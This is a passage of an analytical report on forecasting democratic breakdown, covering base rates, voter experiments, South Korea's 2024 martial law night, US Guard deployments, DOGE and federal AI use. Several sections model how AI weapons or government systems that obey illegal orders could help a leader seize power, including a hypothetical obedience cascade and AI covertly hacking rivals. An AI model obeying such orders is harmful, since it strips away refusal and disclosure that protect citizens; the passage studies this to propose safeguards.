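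In the older research, income changes the answer more than any other factor. Adam Przeworski, Michael Alvarez, José Antonio Cheibub and Fernando Limongi examined democracies between 1950 and 1990 in *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996). The first two columns below give their results, and the third applies the same conversion.

| Yearly income per person (1985 dollars) | Risk of breakdown per year | Risk over ten years |
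|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 12% | 72% |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | 6% | 46% |
| $2,000 to $4,000 | 3% | 26% |
| $4,000 to $6,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Above about $6,000 | No breakdowns | No breakdowns |

In a 1997 article, Przeworski and Limongi counted 736 years of democratic life above the top income threshold without a collapse, but the risk could still be above zero. A statistical rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of years without a failure, puts the yearly risk at no more than about 0.4%, or 4% over ten years. The real ceiling is somewhat higher because consecutive years in one country, such as Sweden, are not independent tests. The record has also become less clear-cut since 1990. Hungary was well above the threshold when V-Dem reclassified it as an autocracy in 2018, although its voters have since removed the government responsible.

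A democracy's age is harder to separate from its income, since most old democracies are rich. Przeworski and his co-authors found that among countries with similar incomes, a democracy that had lasted longer was not much safer. But Democracy Digest's *Democratic resilience* reports that Agnes Cornell, Jørgen Møller and Svend-Erik Skaaning found that democracy improved even in the 1930s in countries with a robust democratic legacy and many civic associations. A long democratic history may therefore help most in a crisis, an effect that averages over ordinary years would not show.

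### Once a decline has started

The odds look much worse for a democracy already in decline. Vanessa Boese and her co-authors found that only one in five avoided breakdown once autocratization had begun. They count 59 episodes of autocratization since 1993, of which 36 (61%) ended in breakdown. That share probably understates the danger because it counts unfinished episodes as survivals.

Many of the democracies that broke down came back. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which a country turns back towards democracy soon after a decline, which V-Dem now calls "U-turns". According to a policy brief from the V-Dem Institute, U-turns restored democracy after 54% of breakdowns in the last 30 years. These recoveries made up 42% of all declines that began in democracies. The two percentages imply that out of 100 democracies in decline, 42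 broke down and recovered, about 36 broke down without such a recovery, and about 22 avoided breakdown, which agrees with Boese's one in five.

Recoveries can be fragile. Zambia's voters replaced their government in 2021, and the country regained its status as a democracy the next year. But V-Dem reclassified it as an autocracy in 2025, after the new government attacked the same freedoms.

The 78% figure would be badly misleading for a country whose government has only begun to confront judges, because V-Dem counts only serious declines, in which yearly falls add up to more than 0.1 on its 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy. Robert Kaufman argues that backsliding that does not end in collapse is much more common than studies of breakdown suggest. Boese and Kaufman can both be right, because a lower threshold for backsliding includes many more countries that recover.

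V-Dem's breakdowns are also less final than takeovers, because voters can sometimes still remove the government. V-Dem classed Mauritius as an autocracy in 2023, and its voters changed the government at an election in 2024. The 36% of declines that led to breakdown without a U-turn are therefore a closer match for takeover. That figure is still too high as an estimate of takeovers, because it would also include autocracies whose rulers could lose the next election.

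The Democracy Report 2026 gives a lower figure, 54%, but it describes only the countries in decline today, so forecasters should not use it as a failure rate. Of the 28 democracies now on the report's list of declining countries, 15 have broken down. Eight of the other 13 joined the list only this year or last, so they have had little time to break down. Countries also leave the list when they recover, as South Korea did, or when a stable autocracy has replaced the democracy, as in Russia.

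### Why voters rarely stop it early

Few democratic declines stop before breakdown, even though most people in democracies say they support democracy. In *Democracy in America*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested one explanation, that voters dislike abuses but dislike the other party more.

Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik showed a nationally representative sample of Americans pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature and asked which they would vote for. The candidates differed in party, policies and personal background. Some also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that support the other party or ignoring rulings by judges that party appointed. Others had a harmless entry instead, such as, in the Polarization Research Lab's example, having served on a committee that sets the legislature's schedule. Respondents had already stated their party and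 policy views, so the researchers could measure how much disagreement on policy a voter would accept to avoid an undemocratic candidate.

Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of their votes on average. The loss was only about 3.5% in match-ups that resembled real American elections, with candidates from different parties holding typical party policies. With a loss that size, a candidate who would otherwise have received 52% of the vote would still win with 50.2%, but one who would have received 51% would lose. The penalty was smaller still among strong partisans and when the two candidates' policies were far apart, because voters then gave up more by switching candidates.

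In *When Trump stretches democratic norms, do voters care* (2018), Graham and Svolik reported that Democrats in the experiment were just as unwilling as Republicans to abandon their own side's candidates. They also warned that when each side believes the other has stopped respecting the rules, each has a reason to stop too.

Because imaginary candidates are an imperfect guide, Graham and Svolik also studied a real case. On the eve of Montana's 2017 special election for the US House, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, physically attacked a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare votes cast before and after the attack. Gianforte still won, but he lost some support, mostly in politically moderate precincts.

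The experiment may even overstate how readily voters punish abuses, because respondents were told of each abuse as undisputed fact, whereas a real government denies it and friendly media repeat the denial. But voters can also remove an undemocratic government for ordinary reasons. According to Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, in the rare cases where a decline stopped short of breakdown, the would-be autocrat had typically made a critical error such as mismanaging the economy. Elections can therefore protect democracy even when few people vote to protect it, as long as votes still decide who governs. A government's popularity and the state of the economy are better guides to whether it will lose an election than polls showing that people value democracy.

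### Setting the starting probability

| What the rate counts | Rate | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of any democracy since 1993 | About 1.6% a year, or 15% over ten years | The observer knows little about the country |
| Breakdown of a rich democracy, 1950 to 1990 | None; at most about 0.4% a year, or 4% over ten years | The country is rich and no decline has begun |
| Breakdown after a serious decline has begun | About 78% of declines | V-Dem or a similar source has recorded a decline |
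| Breakdown without a U-turn | About 36% of declines | The question is whether a decline will become lasting |

For the United States at the start of 2025, before that year's events, the two ten-year figures give a range of roughly 4% to 15%. The country's wealth and long history are reasons to choose a figure near the bottom, as is the definition of takeover, which is stricter than V-Dem's definition of breakdown. Hungary's record since 1990 is a reason not to go much lower. About 5% over ten years is a fair starting figure, but this is a judgement, and 2% or 10% would not be an obvious mistake.

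An observer who accepts V-Dem's finding that a serious decline is now under way could start from 36% instead. That figure comes mostly from younger and poorer democracies, and soldiers overthrew some of them, so it is probably too high for the United States. V-Dem recorded the decline because of the weakening of Congress and the attacks on the press in 2025, so anyone who starts from 36% and then raises the estimate for those events counts them twice. Starting from 5% and adding each signal separately avoids this double counting and makes the reasoning easier for others to check.

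None of these rates comes from a state run largely by AI. In the cases behind them, people staffed the ministries, carried the weapons and counted the votes, so the rates already reflect the officials who stalled and the soldiers who stayed in barracks. Replacing those people with AI could raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the systems obey unlawful orders. No past case shows by how much, so any precise correction to the 5% would have no basis. Observers can check how far the state still depends on people who could refuse such orders, starting with those who carry the weapons.

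## Whether soldiers and police can still refuse

Soldiers and police can stop a seizure of power without openly defying orders. If enough of them act slowly, legislators, judges and crowds have time to respond. The clearest recent example is the night of martial law in South Korea in December 2024, and later investigations established much of what happened almost minute by minute.

### Six hours in Seoul

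President Yoon Suk Yeol had been fighting the opposition-controlled National Assembly over his budget and its impeachments of his officials. At 22:27 on 3 December, he declared martial law in a televised address. An hour later, his martial law commander banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. But the constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by majority vote, so the plan depended on keeping lawmakers from voting.

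Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun told senior commanders by video that he would punish anyone who disobeyed. Police had blocked the Assembly's entrances by 23:04. Special forces were to arrive by helicopter, but the command that controls Seoul's restricted airspace rejected their requests to fly in several times because it did not know what the flights were for. It gave permission at 23:31, 43 minutes after the first request. Lawmakers used the time to get past the police, and the Speaker and the opposition leader climbed fences.

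Airborne troops broke in through the windows at 00:36. Staff piled furniture against the doors of the main chamber and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. Shortly before 00:50, Yoon ordered two commanders to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. One of them, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, later testified that he thought the order was clearly illegal and told his troops not to enter the chamber. He had also refused to give individual soldiers live ammunition. Troops on their way to seize an election commission building drove slowly and stopped at rest areas.

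At 01:02, the 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to lift martial law. Soldiers began to withdraw nine minutes later, and the cabinet formally ended martial law at 04:30, about six hours after it began.

Officers who feared prosecution had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance. The refusals were also partial. The national police chief testified that he ignored a request to track politicians' locations because it was illegal, but police had blocked the Assembly that same night. Kwak sent soldiers to the building before he balked at the last order. Still, troops were inside for 26 minutes before the vote and never took the chamber, which fits the officers' accounts. Partial refusal was enough because the plan depended on stopping the Assembly before it voted.

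Yoon had tried to put loyal people in senior posts. He gave top security jobs to men from his old high school, and Kwak became a three-star general under Yoon after earlier governments had passed him over three times. But the soldiers below them did not know the plan. Most learned their destination only on the way, and some heard about martial law from the news.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It found that his decree had no legal grounds and did not follow the required procedures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). In February 2026, a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He argues that declaring martial law was a warning to the opposition and not in itself an insurrection. The appeals court will give its verdict on 26 January 2027, according to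 The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

Yoon's bodyguards obeyed him for longer than the army did. On 3 January 2025, about 200 presidential personnel turned back investigators who had come with a warrant to arrest him, and the investigators succeeded only on a second attempt. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence* describes how the guards prepared with barbed wire and practised forming human chains. In July 2026, the Supreme Court held that the guards' actions were not legitimate security work and upheld a seven-year sentence that also covered Yoon's treatment of his cabinet and his falsified paperwork. Martial law had failed a month before the guards' stand, so expecting to win cannot fully explain their obedience. A small force that works only for the leader may be harder to turn against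 him.

### Why a few units can be enough

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination problem in which each commander acts on what he expects the others to do. His own opinion of the order may matter less. Davidson's remark that a tenth of an army can win draws on this book.

Suppose a commander thinks an order to join a coup is illegal, and each outcome is scored by how bad it would be for him. Joining a coup that fails scores 10, because he would go to prison. Refusing to join one that succeeds scores 6, because the new rulers would punish him. Joining a successful coup scores 2, because it would trouble his conscience, and refusing to join a failed one scores 0. If he thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, obeying scores 10 − 8*p* on average and refusing scores 6*p*. Obeying is better for him if *p* is above 10/14, or about 71%. So a commander who dislikes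 the order will still carry it out if he is confident enough that others will.

The Assembly's vote therefore changed what commanders expected of each other, as well as the legal position. Kim's video call could have convinced each commander that all the others would obey. But politicians from both main parties publicly opposed martial law. The unanimous vote then gave every commander the same reason to expect martial law to fail, and each knew that the others had seen the vote too.

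This is why a leader may not need to automate a whole army. In a hypothetical example, ten units are stationed around a capital. Eight of their commanders will obey an illegal order only after seeing 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 other units obey, respectively, and the last two will wait for all the rest. No unit will obey first, so the order fails. Now suppose the leader replaces the two most cautious units, a fifth of his force, with machines that obey at once. The two commanders who were waiting for two units to obey now join, which makes four. Four is enough to bring in the next two commanders, and this continues until all ten units are obeying.

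Real commanders would be less predictable. They would also know that a machine's obedience isn't evidence of what other officers think, so it might persuade them less than a colleague's would. If the machines publicly refused the order, they could even encourage commanders to refuse it too. But Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening, so an obedient minority can be dangerous even if no one else joins it.

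Partial automation helps a leader in this way only if four things are true of the automated part:

- It carries out his orders even when they are illegal.
- It can do something a seizure of power requires, such as holding a building or blocking a road. A missile-defence battery cannot arrest a legislator.
- A few people can direct it without help from crews, technicians or air controllers who might stall.
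- The remaining human units cannot stop it, or will not try.

With late-2026 technology, software could probably have cleared the helicopters to fly in Seoul and tracked the politicians, but it could not have removed 190 people from a barricaded chamber.

### Whom an autonomous weapon obeys

American soldiers swear to support the Constitution, and military law requires them to obey only lawful orders. A soldier who refuses an order still risks punishment, because military courts presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly not. An autonomous weapon is not bound by an oath, so somebody must decide in advance what it will do when the head of state orders something illegal.

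Forethought describes a scenario in which military officials hurry to replace soldiers with AI-controlled robots during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but give no clear guidance on which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out his illegal orders in some situations, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots.

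Armed forces have a serious reason to resist a strict legal check on their weapons. A weapon that pauses for a legal objection could lose a battle, and an enemy might learn to fake the objection. These risks matter much more for a ship's missile defences than for robots patrolling a capital in peacetime. A country could therefore let its weapons respond quickly to foreign attack but require approval from two separate institutions, such as a military commander and a judge, before anyone used them against people at home.

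American rules do not go that far. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (revised in January 2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or cyber tools, either of which could help a government control a city.

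The directive also leaves open whether a weapon should follow the president or a court when the two disagree. It does not limit how many weapons one person may direct, so a single officer could control a thousand drones that had all passed review. To prevent this, Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. AI companies can set their own limits, but Congress could make such rules binding. The directive is only department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote.

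### How far machines have replaced people

Police forces use software to read number plates, match faces and draft reports, and some send drones to emergencies ahead of officers. These tools save police time and help them find people, but officers still make the arrests.

The National Guard deployment in Washington, D.C. shows roughly how many people it still takes to patrol a city. The force peaked at about 5,000 in the summer of 2026 and still numbered about 2,900 in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026). The government awarded a $292 million contract to house them in apartments. Frudd (2026) reports in *Hegseth Authorizes National Guard To Use Military Vehicles, Boats, Patrol Cars* that the Pentagon expects the extended mission to cost an additional $1.4 billion. On 29 October, Secretary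 of War Pete Hegseth authorised equipment for the mission, including up to 60 patrol cars, military vehicles and boats.

A government that could patrol a city with machines would have little reason to pay for so many soldiers and their apartments. The troops' presence shows that the government would still need soldiers to carry out an illegal order, though it doesn't show that they would refuse.

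### The National Guard in American cities

State governors normally command the National Guard, which consists mostly of part-time soldiers. In June 2025, President Donald Trump took control of 4,000 California Guard members without Governor Gavin Newsom's consent and sent troops to Los Angeles, where people were protesting immigration enforcement. FOX LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that the administration said violent demonstrations justified the order. The administration also said the troops would protect federal staff and property. Trump later tried to use the Guard in Portland and Chicago.

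In all three cities he relied on a law that lets a president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. District judges ruled against him each time, but appeals judges let the Los Angeles and Portland deployments go ahead because they thought courts should defer heavily to his judgement.

In the Chicago case, *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in December 2025 to leave the ban on deploying the National Guard in place. The case involved about 300 Guard members, according to Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion. Trump wanted them to aid immigration enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago*, 2025).

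Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* explains that the majority read "regular forces" as the professional military, whereas the government had assumed it meant civilian law enforcement. A president could therefore call up the Guard under this statute only if the army would not be enough. Five justices added that the statute probably applies only where the army could legally enforce the law, which the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids unless Congress has made an exception. Trump then announced that he would withdraw the Guard from all three cities, but said he might return in a "much different and stronger form".

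On 23 October 2026, an appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Los Angeles order was unlawful. According to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026), the majority found that Trump's claim of a rebellion fell outside the "range of honest judgment". The dissenting judge, a Trump appointee, thought the court should not have ruled because the administration had wanted to drop its appeal.

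The same three judges had let the deployment proceed in June 2025, so a soldier who received the order that month could hardly have been sure it was illegal. Refusal works best against orders that are obviously wrong, such as dragging lawmakers out of a chamber. When an order's legality is in dispute, soldiers will usually obey and leave the question to the courts. The courts took sixteen months to settle it for Los Angeles, far longer than the roughly two and a half hours the Assembly had to act in Seoul.

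The Insurrection Act also lets a president use the professional military at home in some circumstances, and the Supreme Court did not rule that out. According to Just Security, the administration created a practical obstacle for itself when its lawyers argued that Guard members suit American streets better than professional soldiers because they know the area and have ties to the community. Those ties may also make Guard members more reluctant to use force against their neighbours. A president can avoid this problem by sending troops from elsewhere, and in October 2025 Texas Guard members were at a base in Illinois.

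Washington is different because it has no governor, and the president already commands its Guard. Trump sent troops there in August 2025, saying violent crime had the city under siege. His lawyers rely on an 1889 militia law and call the deployment a striking success. District Judge Jia Cobb ruled the deployment illegal in November 2025, but an appeals court let the troops stay while the case continues, reasoning that the president may have a "unique power" in the capital. The Pentagon has extended the mission to 20 January 2029, the day Trump's term ends.

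Crime figures only partly support the government's justification. According to Frudd, Washington had 26% fewer killings between January and early November 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but 12% more violent crime overall. The comparison is a poor test of the troops' effect, because crime was already falling before they came and they were present for the last part of the 2025 period.

South Korea's defence ministry counted about 1,580 troops in the whole martial law operation, in which Yoon tried to close parliament. Washington has had more soldiers than that on its streets, but for very different tasks, mainly patrols, support for arrests and clean-up work. Still, a president who wanted to stop Congress from meeting would already have troops nearby, so whether they obeyed would matter more than how fast he could bring them in.

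### What to watch

*The leader removes people who would object.* Military lawyers, senior commanders or defence ministers lose their posts early, especially after opposing an order. Defence ministries usually announce these changes, and in the United States the Senate publishes the successors' nominations. Yoon's earlier defence minister, Shin Won-sik, opposed martial law when Yoon raised the idea at a dinner in March 2024. By September, Kim had replaced him. In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the US Army and Air Force, saying they were not well suited to the job. Leaders often replace advisers for ordinary reasons, and the South Korean reshuffle could have seemed routine. The signal is weaker if the replacements rise through normal promotion and still give unwelcome legal advice.

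*An armed unit answers directly to the leader.* Government budgets and the decrees that create new units should show who commands them, how many people they employ and what weapons they have. Every head of state needs bodyguards, so the existence of such a unit is weak evidence of a takeover. It is more worrying if the unit grows beyond what protection requires, or has powers to arrest people or police protests. If its members comply with court warrants and its commander answers questions from the legislature, that is evidence against a takeover.

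*Troops stay in cities without a clear end.* Court filings and defence ministry statements give the size, tasks and end date of a deployment. In an Associated Press report, the law professor Margaret Hu said that some people see the indefinite length of the Washington deployment as evidence that no emergency justifies it. But a city may have a real crime problem, and some residents may welcome the soldiers. A deployment is less worrying if the government withdraws the troops after losing in court, as Trump's did in three cities, and more worrying if they are given new tasks near polling places or the legislature.

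*One person can direct automated forces at home.* Procurement notices, budget documents and auditors' reports may show what a system can do, who supplies it and how many people must approve its use, though secrecy rules will hide some of this. A single approving officer makes sense for missile defence, where there is no time to consult a committee, but much less sense for machines that could surround a building in the capital. Requiring approval from two people who answer to different institutions would count against the signal, as would published tests in which the machines refuse illegal orders.

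*Obeying an illegal order becomes safe.* Pardon lists, court-martial records and promotion announcements show how a government treats people who broke the law for it and people who refused to. Suppose the invented commander in the example expects a pardon, so he would lose only 2 points by joining a failed coup. He will then obey if he thinks the coup has about a 33% chance of succeeding, down from about 71% before. Punishments and pardons can also be legitimate, because an army has to punish some disobedience and a pardon can correct an unfair conviction. If courts can still clear soldiers who refused an illegal order, and those who obeyed one still go to prison, that is evidence that obeying has not become safe.

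## Whether civil servants can still refuse

When Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, he needed his soldiers for one night. A party that tilts elections over several years needs tax auditors, prosecutors, grant officers and clerks every working day. AI can also take over their work sooner than a soldier's, because much of it is reading files and writing letters.

### How officials get in a leader's way

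Suppose a minister orders a tax agency with 10,000 officials to audit everyone who gave money to the main opposition party. Like the benefits agency's caseworkers, these officials can resist through discretion, delay, refusal or disclosure.

When an AI system does the audits, discretion moves to whoever writes the system's instructions. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, point out that written law never fully settles what a government does, so presidents, appointees and civil servants all use their own judgement. When human staff do the work, thousands of people exercise that judgement, and the career officials among them usually outlast the president.

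*Delay* gives courts time to intervene. Human auditors would need months to get through the donor list, and the first donors to receive letters could ask a judge to protect the rest. An AI system could open every audit overnight. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, warn that people would then have to seek a remedy after the harm, which is difficult against the federal government. But a slow agency also holds up people's refunds.

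Whether officials refuse an illegal order depends on what they stand to lose. American law protects those who refuse, and prosecutors under a later president may charge those who obey. Officials also have consciences. An AI system will refuse only if its developers have trained it to. O'Keefe and his co-authors, who are legal scholars, expect developers to make government systems obedient unless the law requires otherwise.

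*Disclosure* by insiders brought the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib to public attention. An AI system would normally keep its government's secrets, so officials might give it their most controversial work. A record of the system's instructions could partly replace disclosure by insiders, but only if someone outside the minister's control can read it.

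### The arithmetic of leaks

If *n* people know about an unlawful order and each independently has a probability *p* of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nobody has measured *p*, but if it were 0.1%, the chance that 10,000 officials would all stay silent would be 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. If an AI system and 20 operators did the same work, the chance that all 20 operators would stay silent would be 0.999^20, or about 98%.

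Real officials don't decide independently, because they have the same bosses, read the same news and fear the same punishments. The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance that fear silences everyone and, otherwise, a 0.2% chance that each person speaks out, which keeps the average chance at 0.1%.

| People who know of the order | Chance of silence if they decide independently | Chance of silence if fear may silence everyone |
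|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 51% |
| 700 | 50% | 62% |
| 20 | 98% | 98% |

Fear removes most of the protection that large numbers provide, but it makes almost no difference to the group of 20, which provided very little protection to begin with.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who handles the order can see that it is unlawful. An auditor with one donor's file may notice nothing odd. If only 500 of the 10,000 officials see enough to recognise the pattern, the chance that nobody speaks out rises to about 61%, even if they decide independently. Operators of an AI system would see the whole instruction, so each might be more likely to object than an ordinary auditor. But each of the 20 operators would need about a 39% chance of speaking out to give the same protection as 10,000 independent officials. The minister would also probably choose operators he trusted.

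Staff cuts alone do little to keep a secret. Halving the agency to 5,000 people raises the chance that nobody reveals it to only 0.7%. A government can make silence far more likely by frightening its officials, or by automating so much of the work that only a few dozen people need to know.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in early 2025 to cut federal spending. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, led it unofficially for its first few months. The Washington Post reported that DOGE ran sensitive government data through AI programs to find spending to cut. An official who had been tracking the team told the newspaper that DOGE's ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines".

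Some of DOGE's allies said similar things openly. Thomas Shedd, who ran the technology arm of the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency, told his staff that a smaller workforce would be a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". Eryk Salvaggio quoted the remark in *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025) and described a coup "cubicle by cubicle". He argued that the AI only had to look like a plausible replacement until the staff had gone, even if it worked badly. Leaders could then redirect an agency by editing its chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer.

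Very little of this automation had happened by September 2025. *AI in Government*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, found few successful examples and little saving, even though both are critics of DOGE who had warned about its plans. DOGE had introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" and planned to use it to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules, but that plan doesn't show that software has replaced the people who write the rules.

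Salvaggio's essay is better evidence of what some officials hoped for than of what they built. He could reply that he predicted the automation would fail. But if the AI never had to work, the damage came from removing the staff, which a government can do without AI.

The courts limited the job cuts only in part. In May 2025, District Judge Susan Illston paused large-scale layoffs across the executive branch, reasoning that a president needs Congress's cooperation to reorganise agencies that Congress created. The Supreme Court lifted her order because it thought Trump's instruction to plan the layoffs was probably lawful, but it took no position on any agency's plan, according to MS NOW's *Supreme Court grants Trump appeal to lift order*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, saying that judges would struggle to decide the case meaningfully once the changes had happened.

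The cuts may even have slowed automation. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that the previous administration recruited AI specialists in 2024, and that recent hires were among the easiest to dismiss. It is unclear how many of the specialists left. Since the start of 2025, the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise.

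### Schedule Policy/Career

The administration has also made some officials easier to fire. In October 2020, Trump ordered a new job category called Schedule F, which President Biden cancelled before any agency had used it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for federal employment, revived it in February 2026 as Schedule Policy/Career. OPM's rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), lets agencies dismiss career officials in "policy-influencing" posts without the usual procedures, and those officials cannot appeal. About 94% of the 40,500 public comments opposed the rule, but the commenters were not a representative sample of voters.

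OPM first estimated that Schedule Policy/Career would cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce. The order Trump signed on 3 June 2026 covered just under 8,000, 97% of them at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. There were already about 4,000 political appointees, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026). The president can now dismiss about 12,000 people at will, three times as many as before but only 0.6% of a workforce of 2 million. A senior official told reporters that there were no plans to add more posts, but the administration has not ruled it out.

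These 8,000 people run regional offices, draft regulations and oversee grants, so an unlawful order would probably pass through some of them, and they would see more of it than their staff. The list also includes several chief information officers, their deputies and other posts dealing with data and AI, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*. These officials are well placed to approve or block changes to an agency's AI systems. If automation leaves only a few people able to refuse, many of them may hold jobs like these.

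OPM's director, Scott Kupor, says that there will be no loyalty tests and that whistleblowers keep their protections. Everett Kelley, president of the largest federal employees' union, says that people who used to report waste and fraud will now be afraid to. If Kelley is right, the new rule moves officials from the middle column of the table above to the last one. Nobody can yet show that this has happened. Evidence would come from who loses a job under the rule and what they had objected to beforehand.

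Courts have stopped some dismissals. When the government tried to fire intelligence officers for their temporary work on diversity programmes, an appeals court held that they had a right to seek reassignment and to appeal. The agencies' past failure to follow their own procedures was no excuse, according to Law&Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*. In October 2026, District Judge Jesse Furman ruled against "Article II" firings, which the administration justified by the president's constitutional powers. He said that accepting its argument against the civil service law would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers*). Lawsuits against Schedule Policy/Career itself were still pending when Trump signed the June order.

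### What the federal AI inventory counts

The best public record of automation is a list of AI uses that most federal agencies must report each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. The 2025 list, which OMB published in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026; Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026).

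Both articles say the total rose by 105% in a year, but Brookings gives 69%. The two percentages start from different counts for 2024. The 105% starts from 1,757 uses, and the government's chief information officer announced more than 1,700 in January 2025 (Martorana 2025, *AI in Action*). The Brookings figure implies a 2024 total of a little over 2,100. Changes in reporting also inflated the growth. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use hadn't changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

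Where agencies reported a use's stage of development, nearly 60% of uses were pilots or had not yet been deployed. About 9% of all 3,611 uses had been retired, which leaves roughly three in ten in regular operation.

The list also omits the Department of Defense, parts of the intelligence community, and AI that DOGE deployed. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify common commercial products in bulk instead of listing each use. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the main federal agencies had each given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Even a complete list would not show how many people AI had replaced, because it would include tools that only assist people, such as a chatbot that helps an auditor write letters the auditor can still refuse to send.

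Agencies classify 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences for someone. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). "Principal basis" is open to interpretation. If a system ranks people for investigation and an official then signs the paperwork, the agency can say the official made the decision. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had classified as risky in 2024 but not in 2025, including nine in federal law enforcement. It also found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about risks.

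Even the most alarming entries can have ordinary explanations. The Department of Health and Human Services uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) observe that objections to this are mostly about the policy, because agencies are supposed to follow executive orders. They also defend border officers' use of AI translation when no interpreter is available. Their main complaint is that most entries are only about a sentence long. That is too short to show who can change a system's instructions or whether anybody checks what it does.

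### AI as a "cognitive proxy"

In a research agenda for the Institute for Law & AI and the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and his co-authors hypothesize that AI will strengthen the executive branch against Congress and the courts unless policy prevents it. One reason they give is that AI could act as a "cognitive proxy", carrying the president's preferences into every decision his administration makes.

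A president's wishes now reach a grant officer through a chain of orders, memos and meetings, and each person in the chain interprets them. The president can't read every application. An AI system given a detailed account of his views could read them all and recommend the decisions he would probably make. The health department's grant checks are a narrow version of this. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, has suggested using AI more widely to compare orders and policy documents and keep agencies' work "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent".

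The agenda also describes a danger that calculations about leaks leave out. An AI system could act online, for example by hacking a rival politician, without revealing that it worked for the government. Even if the victim discovered the attack, a court might not know whom to hold responsible.

Much of the agenda consists of questions about how to rebuild the checks that human staff now provide:

- Could government AI report suspected crimes to Congress automatically, or comply with subpoenas and court orders without waiting for an official's permission? This would restore some disclosure, but a system that reported too readily could expose real secrets.
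- When does human approval make somebody responsible for a decision? An official who has to approve 5,000 letters in an eight-hour day has less than six seconds for each, so his signature wouldn't mean much.
- Do inspectors general, who investigate agencies from inside, and the Government Accountability Office, which does so for Congress, have the powers and skills to examine these systems?
- Which kinds of bureaucratic friction protect liberty, and which merely waste time?

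The agenda does not oppose government use of AI, and some of its contributors want a lot of it. It also acknowledges that the best systems have yet to fundamentally change how the executive branch works. Its claim that future systems may be "perfectly obedient" is a conjecture about what developers will build, and some researchers are trying to build law-following AI instead.

Schneier and Sanders make a related argument about speed. They describe the civil service as ballast, because its size and continuity resist sudden changes of direction. A president who wants different behaviour from tens of thousands of people has to persuade or replace them, which is a huge undertaking. If AI did their work, he could replace the model or edit its rules, as in the benefits agency. The next president could reverse the change just as quickly, so each election would decide more, and a governing party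 would have more to fear from losing.

### The case for presidential control

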